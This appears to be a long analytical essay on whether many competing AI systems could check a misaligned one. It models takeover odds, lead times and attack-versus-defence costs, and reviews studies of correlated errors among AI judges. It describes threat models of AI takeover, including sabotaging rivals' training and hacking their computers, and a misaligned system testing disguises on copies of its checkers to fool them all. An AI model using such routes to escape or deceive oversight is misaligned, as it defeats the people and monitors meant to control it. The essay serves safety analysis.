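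Foresight Institute's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that a world of many AIs can get stuck in situations where everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off. It suggests giving people personal AIs that find and negotiate deals and help large groups commit to them. Such AIs could have organised food buyers to sign long contracts before the grain company lost its valleys. Their bargaining position would have been strong while people bought 70 percent of everything, but weak once people bought only 5 percent.

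### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out that people notice what is happening to them and organise against it, and that their opponents organise in turn. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the AI arrives.

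That is a good objection to any story in which people passively accept their decline. But a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers' labour, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government with AI police might predict protests and stop them. The outcome probably depends on whether people resist while they still have these forms of pressure. In the twelve-firm example, people's incomes were still rising when they lost most of their influence.

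### Wars between AIs

Checking can also be dangerous when it relies on threats. In a story Critch calls "Flash War", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. In his second version, people make the final decision, but this doesn't help because they act on the same false report.

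Adding more AI systems to check one another can increase the risk of war. If each system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war, the chance of war over fifty years is about 10 percent with two systems and about 63 percent with twenty. Real systems could lower this risk by waiting for confirmation before retaliating, but that would make them easier to attack by surprise.

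Peace between AIs may not be safe for people either. In another of Critch's stories, three networks of self-building factories avoid war by dividing the Earth among themselves. Each then covers its territory with factories as fast as it can, partly to be ready if the others attack.

### Hostile AIs might attack too early

Hostility among AIs could also protect people by making AIs attack before they are ready. An AI that wants to take over would usually prefer to wait until it is stronger, but while it waits, people keep building AIs with other goals, including new versions of it that want something slightly different.

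Suppose an AI has a 1 percent chance of defeating people today and would then have to fight every other AI for control, with equal odds for each. If its chance against people doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, its overall chance peaks at about 7 percent after six or seven years, so it waits. If its chance against people instead grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so it does best to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. If many AIs were in this position, people would see a series of failed attacks and learn of the danger. AIs would also have reason to report each other, both to remove a rival and to win people's trust.

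This assumes that the AIs can't agree to share control, but Yudkowsky expects them to do so. An AI might also provoke a rival into a limited attack so that governments restrict new AIs, which would give the first AI more time. People also have to be able to act on the warnings. They could shut down every AI at once by cutting the electricity, but this gets harder as hospitals and food supplies come to depend on AIs. In the twelve-firm example, there would be no attack to warn them.

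### Living beside a stronger group

Weaker groups sometimes do well beside stronger groups that cooperate in ways the weaker ones can't match. Cats get food, affection and medical care from people. But people also agree to have cats spayed, and the cats can't take part in that decision. Kindergarten children who want more cookies face teachers and school boards with a century of experience handling children.

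The Amish have done better. They have kept their way of life in North America, though they couldn't in Europe. Their communities expel members who sue, so doctors in the United States trust their promise not to, and this lets them negotiate lower medical fees. They still have disputes with governments over matters such as putting bright orange safety triangles on their buggies.

The Amish have money, a promise that others value, and courts that treat them as citizens. People living among AIs might be in a similar position if they still controlled something the AIs needed, such as electricity. Otherwise their position would be more like that of cats, whose care depends on people continuing to like them.

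## Whether one system can outmatch the rest

If the twenty systems are equally strong, each has 5 percent of their combined money, hardware and skill, and the trading system has to beat opponents that together have nineteen times its resources. It could do that only if it used its resources much more effectively than they did, or grew much faster. Advocates of peer checking expect neither, and an old argument about board games gives their view some support.

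### Copying a rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would be guaranteed to win, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to AI. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people divide into 99 equal groups, each group has as much as the AI. Whatever plan the AI uses to gain influence over the future, each group can use a matching plan. By symmetry, each group ends up with as much influence as the AI, so people keep 99 percent. Christiano took this symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. His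 assumption is that a matching plan always exists.

In the twenty-system case, if the trading system can gain by renting data centres and training a better version of itself, the bank's system can do the same. It doesn't have to find out what the trading system is doing, because an equally capable system can work out an equally good plan for itself. A majority can match a minority's plan in this way, but the reverse isn't always possible, because a system that owns a twentieth of the world's servers can't use a plan that depends on owning most of them.

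Christiano treats this as a reasonable default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first is that alignment may be hard. If companies can build very capable AIs but can't choose their goals, then building a smarter AI is a good plan only for a system that shares the goals such AIs end up with. A milder version of the problem is that it is easier to train an AI, or run an institution, to pursue something measurable, such as profit, than something vague, such as a good life.

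People are also fragile because they need food, clean air and time to decide what they want. An AI that needs none of these can threaten all three. If a loyal AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival AI can defeat it by changing the owner's mind.

Another exception concerns threats. Suppose people and an AI are equally strong, and each values winning at 1. People value the destruction of everything at 0 and a win by the AI at 0.7, because they expect to survive it. The AI values every outcome except its own win at 0. People move first and can attack, wait or give up. If they wait, the AI has the same choice. An attack gives the attacker a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying everything. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

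The AI would attack, since 0.6 is better than 0.5. People can therefore expect 0.42 from waiting, 0.6 from attacking and 0.7 from giving up. They give up, even though they are as strong as the AI and move first. The symmetry argument fails because it applies only when one side's loss is always the other's gain, and in this game both sides can lose.

The last exception on Christiano's list is that people care about things besides influence over the future. If the AI with 1 percent of resources spends everything on gaining influence and people spend a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of influence rises to about 9 percent. This resembles Millidge's point about AIs that put everything into growth. In a talk about competition after AGI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this kind of disadvantage could last even if people solve alignment.

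An AI that waits for its owner's approval is also at a disadvantage, because it can't use a plan the owner doesn't understand, while a misaligned AI can. The loyal AI could copy such a plan, but its owner may never allow it.

Most of these exceptions put people at a disadvantage to AIs, but they give the trading system much less of an advantage over the bank's system, since neither needs clean air. AIs could therefore stay roughly equal to one another while they all pull ahead of people. This doesn't hold for a checker whose owner keeps it under tight control, because it will be slower to match what an uncontrolled rival does.

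### When attack costs less than defence

Having more resources than an attacker helps only if defence doesn't take far more resources than attack. Suppose defenders must use *k* units to cancel one unit of attack. An attacker with a share *s* of all resources can then force the others to use *ks* on defence. They have 1 − *s*, so the attacker wins if *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*).

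| Cost of cancelling one unit of attack (*k*) | Share an attacker needs to beat everyone else |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

One system out of twenty equals would win only if *k* were above 19, assuming the other nineteen put all their resources into defence. But they also have ships to run and payments to process. If they put a tenth of their resources into defence while the trading system puts everything into attack, *k* only has to be above 1.9.

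*k* also depends on the kind of attack, which the attacker chooses. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disputes the claim that good AIs would defeat bad ones because most people are good. He argues that a majority of good AIs might lose to a few rogue ones that struck first with a weapon favouring the attacker. His main example is biological weapons, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human armies have seldom used them, largely because a disease can spread back to the side that released it, but that risk wouldn't deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

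In the model's terms, defenders could have a *k* below 1 for nine kinds of attack and still lose to the tenth. Bengio doesn't claim they would certainly lose, and he thinks people should try to prepare countermeasures. But he is right that counting good and bad AIs can't settle whether the defenders would win. He also doubts that a good owner guarantees a good AI, and if he is right, there would be fewer good AIs to count.

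Sharing fixes can reduce the work of defence. If one of the nineteen systems finds a flaw in software that they all use, the others can install its fix with almost no effort, so nineteen cooperating defenders may need to do little more work than one. Attackers can reuse their methods too, but only until the fix arrives, so much depends on how quickly defenders find flaws and distribute fixes.

### When one system grows faster

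A small system can also win by growing faster than the others. Suppose the trading system starts with a twentieth of all resources and doubles them every three months, while the other nineteen systems double theirs once a year. The ratio of its resources to theirs then doubles every four months. To pass all nineteen combined, it has to increase that ratio nineteenfold, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 17 months.

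If attack takes fewer resources than defence, the system can win before that. It needs a fifth of all resources when *k* is 4, which it has after nine months, and a tenth when *k* is 9, which it has after a little over four months.

Actual growth rates are much closer together. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the growth in OpenAI's spending at about threefold a year.

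A system that started with a twentieth of all resources and grew fourfold a year, against rivals growing 3.3-fold, would need about 15 years to surpass their combined resources. The comparison is rough, because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Nobody could sustain fourfold growth for 15 years, since that would multiply the starting amount by a billion. To overtake all the others within two years, a system would have to grow far faster than Anthropic has.

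In both models, the other nineteen systems act as one opponent that sees the threat and pools its resources, and resources count as strength. An alliance would change the shares in either model. The first model leaves out time, so it can't represent a surprise attack or defences built in advance. The second leaves out how others would respond to the growth. Suppliers could stop selling chips to the trading system, and rivals could copy its methods. Its growth would also slow if it had to wait for new factories and power stations.

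### How long a lead has to last

An AI might be able to improve its own software in a few weeks, though it can't build factories that quickly. A lead in self-improvement becomes decisive only if it is long compared with the time the AI takes to double its ability, and if the AI can turn that ability into power before its rivals catch up.

If an AI is *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path and doubles its ability every *T* months, it is 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as able as the rival. A three-month lead makes it twice as able if *T* is three months, eight times as able if *T* is one month, and about eight thousand times as able if *T* is one week. The ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling at the same pace, grows if each doubling comes faster than the last, and shrinks if each one takes longer.

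Early writers on superintelligence thought *T* might be hours or even seconds, because computer chips perform billions of operations per second. But language models need an enormous number of operations for each word, so even fast ones produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments per second. Training a successor still takes months. Training also has diminishing returns, since each further improvement of the same size takes roughly twice the resources.

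There are reasons to expect faster progress too. An AI could rewrite the tools and instructions around its trained network without retraining it. Bengio also points out that once a company has trained one AI as good as the best AI researchers, it can run hundreds of thousands of copies, which might take the company from human-level AI to superintelligence in months.

Models that anyone can download provide some evidence on the first condition. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that they trailed the best closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete. Closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months, so their lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. The downloadable models doubled it every 3.9 months, so they were catching up.

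If one system were 1.74 times as strong as each of nineteen rivals, it could beat them all together only if *k* were above about 11. Task length is a poor measure of strength, and this progress came from companies full of human researchers, so we can't infer from it how quickly an AI could improve itself. The same arithmetic does help to show what a takeover would require. With a four-month lead and a *k* of 1, an AI would have to double its strength slightly more than once a month to outmatch nineteen rivals. With a *k* of 9, doubling every 3.7 months would be enough.

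The second condition is that the AI can convert its ability into power quickly enough. Politics is probably too slow, because elections are years apart. Earning enough money to buy most of the world's chips would probably also take more than a few months. The fastest way to stay ahead may be to break into rivals' computers and delete their models, or secretly sabotage the next ones during training. An AI with a lead of a few months might manage that unless its rivals have very good computer security.

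When the second-placed developer catches up, it shortens the period in which the leader could take over, even if it never gets ahead. But a closer race also leaves both developers less time to make their systems safe. Similarly, security that stops a misaligned leader from disabling its rivals also stops a well-behaved leader from disabling a misaligned rival.

### The gaps in late 2026

Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows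 between releases, so any single figure depends on the date.

Computer security may matter more here than general ability, and the gap between open-weight and closed models is wider there. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a smaller and shrinking gap. Two slightly older open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

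The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for questions they have seen, even unintentionally, so public tests may understate the gap.

None of these measures the gap between the leading companies' closed models, which matters most for peer checking. Equally strong closed models from several companies might be able to restrain one another even if every open-weight model is a year behind. In October, the leading companies were close. Mantell and Stewart gave both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166.

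A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had found that open-weight models had been on average eight points and four months behind closed ones since January. If the same ratio holds here, the five-point jump equals about two and a half months. The companies were nearly level in October, but one release opened a noticeable gap.

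These scores cover models that outsiders can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A misaligned system could well be a company's newest model, still in testing and with no published score. Two companies might release equally good models in the same week while one had a much stronger model that it had not released.

Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which outsiders could measure a model that its developer had kept from the public. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of security tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was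 about three months ahead of the same trend. The evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear, since older models were already good at it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement, mainly in multi-step simulated attacks.

People disagreed about how long this lead lasted. In May, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reported that outside tests suggested a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explained that the ordinary GPT-5.5 had also looked close because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap between the two.

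Mythos Preview's six-month lead did not become permanent. By October, two closed models scored 171 on Mantell and Stewart's security index, above Mythos Preview's 165, and an open-weight model scored 160. An AI trying to take over could still have used those six months.

### Who has the computers

Computing power is much more concentrated than ability. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, and the five averaged about 14 percent each. In the first model, a system with that share beats everyone else if *k* is above about 6. Zuckerberg's rule would therefore work against people if a misaligned system took over one of these companies' data centres.

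But the companies that own data centres aren't always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI adds that Google and Meta don't give all of their own capacity to their main AI laboratories. So a system made by Anthropic or OpenAI depends on suppliers that could cut it off, and one of Anthropic's suppliers is also its competitor. This is a useful check as long as the supplier knows that something is wrong and still controls its own systems.

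Most of the hardware is also in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American government could probably stop most of the world's AI systems if it had to. A system that gained control of the American data centres would have most of the world's computing power, and would win in the first model even if defence took less than half the resources of attack.

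### Defenders with and without a head start

Anthropic used Mythos Preview's lead to help defenders. Under Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million of free use, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models of this kind had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

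Some of this increase may have come from higher spending, since organisations that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them, even with an older model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, data-transfer software that experts had already checked very thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. That fits Epoch AI's view that its main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

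Glasswing shows that a lead of a few months can give defenders time to make many repairs. But they had that lead only because the company with the strongest model chose to share it. If the trading system reached that level first, it would not disclose the flaws it found, and the other nineteen systems would have to find them with weaker tools.

Defenders have no such head start when a fix becomes public before users receive it, because the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the Firefox browser. In a controlled experiment, an open-weight model used fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, so if delivering an update sooner cost one cent per user, the total would be over $2 million,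 about two thousand times the cost of developing one attack.

That is only a partial estimate of *k*, because an attacker still has to reach the victims, and a developer might close the gap with little effort by withholding the details of a fix until users have it. But the model that built these attacks was months behind the best ones, so attackers don't need the strongest system when defenders are slow to use what they already know.

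### What to measure

Companies could settle much of the dispute about how far ahead the leading system is by giving their unreleased models the same private tests and telling an independent body when each model first reached a given score. This would show the gap between the strongest existing systems, which comparisons of released models cannot show.

Researchers could estimate the doubling time by giving an AI a fixed amount of computing power and letting it improve a small model without human ideas. They would record how long each doubling took. A short first doubling would be much less worrying if the second took three times as long. The results might not apply to the largest models, so companies would also have to track how much their own research sped up as AIs did more of it.

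Researchers need to measure *k* separately for each kind of attack. In computer security, they could put copies of the same AI on both sides of a simulated network and raise the defenders' budget until nearly all attacks failed. For biological threats, they could compare the cost and speed of detection, protective equipment and vaccines with the time an outbreak takes to spread, without designing any weapon. The highest *k* would matter more than the average. Researchers would also need to know how much the owners of AI systems actually spend on defence, since in the first model a tenth of the budget gives a tenth of the protection.

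The time an AI needs to turn ability into power is the hardest quantity to measure safely. Closed simulations could test how soon a system with a given advantage could disable its rivals' computers, and how much warning the rivals would have. The simulations couldn't reproduce everything governments and companies might do in response.

Suppose the lead were four months, the doubling time a year and the highest *k* 5. The leader would be about 1.26 times as strong as each of its nineteen rivals. It would need a *k* of about 15 to beat them all if they spent everything on defence, so with a *k* of 5, the rivals could contain it by spending at least about a third of their resources. If the doubling time were one month, the leader would be sixteen times as strong as each rival and would win with any *k* above about 1.2, even if all nineteen spent everything on defence.

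## Whether the checkers share blind spots

Rivals strong enough to contain a dangerous system still have to detect it, and having many of them helps only if they don't all overlook the same things. Suppose nine checkers each miss 30 percent of the bad plans they review. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all nine miss a given plan is 0.3<sup>9</sup>, or about 2 in 100,000. If they always miss the same plans, the chance is still 30 percent.

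Real checkers fall between these extremes. They have *correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that different systems make on the same cases more often than chance would predict. A standard formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Here *N* is the number of checkers and *r* is the average correlation between the mistakes of any two. Averaging *N* independent votes divides the variance by *N*, but averaging correlated votes divides it only by the effective number of votes. Nine correlated votes are worth two independent ones when 1 + 8*r* equals 4.5, or *r* is about 0.44. The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so at that correlation twenty checkers are worth 2.1 independent votes and a million are worth less than 2.3.

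The correlation *r* doesn't determine how often all the checkers fail together. Nine checkers that carry the information of two therefore won't necessarily all miss 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 9 percent, of bad plans, as two independent checkers would. Suppose no checker can see the fault in 16 percent of bad plans, and each misses 17 percent of the others independently. Or suppose every checker catches the crudest half of the bad plans, and each misses 61 percent of the rest independently. In both cases each checker misses about 30 percent of bad plans and *r* is about 0.44, but all nine miss 16 percent of bad plans in the first case and 0.6 percent in the second.

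### Nine judges worth two votes

Most of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which score or classify text in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together were worth only 2.18 independent votes. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, they were worth 1.99.

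All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair, while using the effective number of judges as an exponent would have predicted about 86. For judges with roughly the error rate in the illustration, the measured figure was 5 percent rather than 9 percent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

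Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people isn't always right about them. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed.

Newer models are more accurate than older ones, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model judged 91 to 93 percent of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

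A panel of AI judges can be worth far fewer votes than it has members, though the number depends on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. The same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task, when measured by how closely their votes matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how many different ways they erred.

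### Votes and alarms

Shared errors harm a majority vote more than they harm a system where a single objection starts an investigation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those answering wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote got 84 percent of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

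In Kohli's data, the majority of the nine judges was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If people had investigated every pair on which the judges disagreed, and had always reached the right answer, only 29 errors would have remained. But they would have had to investigate 681 pairs. Investigating such a large share might be reasonable for a few power grid plans, but not for millions of transactions a day.

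Looking for disagreement would never find the other 29, because the judges all gave the same wrong answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging cancels the mistakes that differ between judges and leaves the ones they share.

### Mistakes in common across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mainly through two public collections of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. In one collection, with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random choices. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42 percent, against 13 percent. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

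Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers. According to *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), reviewers flagged about 6 percent of the 5,984 questions they rechecked in MMLU, the test behind the 60 percent figure. If a model's answers differ from the key on 20 percent of questions, faulty keys could account for up to three in ten of its apparent errors, and two good models would naturally agree on those questions.

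Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a better measure of overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

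Suppose two models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 49 percent and both choose the same wrong option on another 3 percent, so chance agreement is 52 percent. If they agree on 76 percent, CAPA is the agreement above chance (0.24) divided by the most there could be (0.48), or 0.5. Independent models score 0. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so it counts a 51–49 preference and a 49–51 preference as nearly the same answer.

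Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes overlapped more. The study compared existing models on multiple-choice tests, and it doesn't prove that greater ability causes the overlap. But if the trend continues, checkers will become more alike as the systems they check become harder for people to judge.

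### Judges that favour similar models

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the analysis allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had done better, scoring 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41.

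*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that each family of models received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges.

Judges can show these biases without being loyal to related models. A judge will mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same one, which is how Kim and colleagues explain why judges overrate models weaker than themselves. Familiar wording also seems to matter. In *Who Judges Matters*, the association between model family and preference fell by 61 percent once the analysis controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge.

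### Where shared mistakes come from

All large language models learn from much the same public internet. If most web pages repeat an error about electrical relays, models from five companies will probably learn it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests two further causes: companies use similar human feedback to train their models to be helpful, and they build them on similar architectures. Companies also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on mistakes along with skills.

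Nobody has yet established how much each cause contributes. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' collections, a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. Both effects are modest compared with the agreement between unrelated models. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so an owner who chooses two suppliers may unknowingly get nearly the same model twice.

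Feedback training may contribute less to shared errors than people suppose. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further with rewards, the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But this was only light training of small models, and Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more among models trained to follow instructions.

Strong models may fail together because only the hardest questions are left for them to get wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each question, and on their main test the correlation between leading models hardly changed. But a question that confuses a weak model may be easy for a strong one, so this adjustment could miss some of the difficulty that strong models share.

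### A few models in millions of copies

Counting AI systems overstates their variety even more than counting models does. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow range of tasks. Most of these would be copies of a few models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

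Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027. This is only a rough guide to the number of leading base models, since one company may train several and computing power is an imperfect measure of ability.

Suppose the twenty systems run on three base models, split seven, seven and six. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models of different families. At those correlations, the twenty systems are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. If each ran on a model from a different family, they would still be equivalent to only 2.0.

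More base models would therefore help little with ordinary mistakes unless they also differed more than current ones do. The number of base models matters much more for faults that arise in a single training run. If one base model picks up an unintended goal, or a particular phrasing reliably deceives it, six or seven of the twenty systems may share that weakness.

### People err together too

Human checkers can share blind spots too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115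 expected if failures were independent.

The checks were still useful. When Ron and colleagues put the programs into every possible group of three and let the majority decide, average failures fell from 387 per million to 131. More than two-thirds of the groups had no failures. Many of the shared bugs came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clearer instructions might prevent some shared errors without changing the models.

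People seem to be more independent than models, although the comparisons are rough. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, but the estimate treated the people as interchangeable and took their majority answer as correct. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 among three older models forecasting world events and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Such figures are inflated because a forecast's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. For example, two forecasters who always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors.

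If the correlation *r* were 0.2 for people and 0.44 for AIs, twenty people would be worth 4.2 independent votes and twenty AIs 2.1. The example of human society therefore supports the claim that checks can work without being fully independent, but AIs would need a lower correlation to provide as much protection per checker as people do.

### Choosing checkers that differ

Designers can look for the variety that Drexler's condition on different histories requires. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If a program can compress two models' texts much better together than separately, the texts share patterns. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also failed together less on ten unrelated tests. The paper's measure of excess joint failure was 0.167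 for the most similar fifth of pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different fifth. An owner could run this comparison on models whose internal workings are secret.

Li and colleagues tried to build a better panel by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two. This raised their measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and slightly raised accuracy. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower, so a weaker judge was more useful than another strong one that repeated the panel's existing mistakes.

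Mixing strong and weak models has limits, however. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was less accurate (91.5 percent) than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3 percent), which had an effective number of 1.4. Part of the weak models' independence comes from being wrong where strong models are right, which does not help catch difficult faults.

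Models from different families don't reliably make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another family didn't reduce the errors it shared with the judge. The best combination of models had an error overlap of 0.34 with that judge and improved accuracy by 10 points when it took over. The most similar combination had an overlap of 0.65 and improved accuracy by 3 points. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 models on deliberately sabotaged code and found that mixing families didn't improve detection.

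These experiments mostly select among existing models. Karnofsky's proposal would directly train checkers to differ by rewarding each one only for finding faults that the others missed, and it deserves a test on current models. The rewards would have to depend on confirmed faults, because otherwise checkers could earn them by raising weak objections that the others had left out.

### From test questions to hidden misconduct

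Answering an exam question is very different from detecting that a trading firm has rented too many servers. All the judges in these experiments were given the same text, whereas in the twenty-system case the bank's system has access to payments and the cloud provider's has access to workloads, so even two copies of one model might detect different things. Giving checkers different evidence could be as valuable as giving them different training, provided that they or their owners can combine what they find.

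Models may also be more varied on open-ended work. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that the results of Claude, GPT and Gemini models were clearly correlated on one of four such tasks, nearly uncorrelated on two and negatively correlated on the fourth. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned the evidence that models give nearly identical free-text answers. They found that some of the apparent sameness came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and that prompting the models differently reliably increased variety.

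But a misaligned system can choose what the checkers see. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges failed together on about one item in twenty. Suppose the trading system can test disguises on its own copies of nine such checkers, and each disguise is like a random item from that experiment. After twenty attempts, it would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that deceives all nine. If the checkers had the same error rates but erred independently, the chance would be about 0.1 percent. A correlation that causes modest harm on random questions can therefore matter much more against a system that searches for shared errors.

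### Telling blindness from collusion

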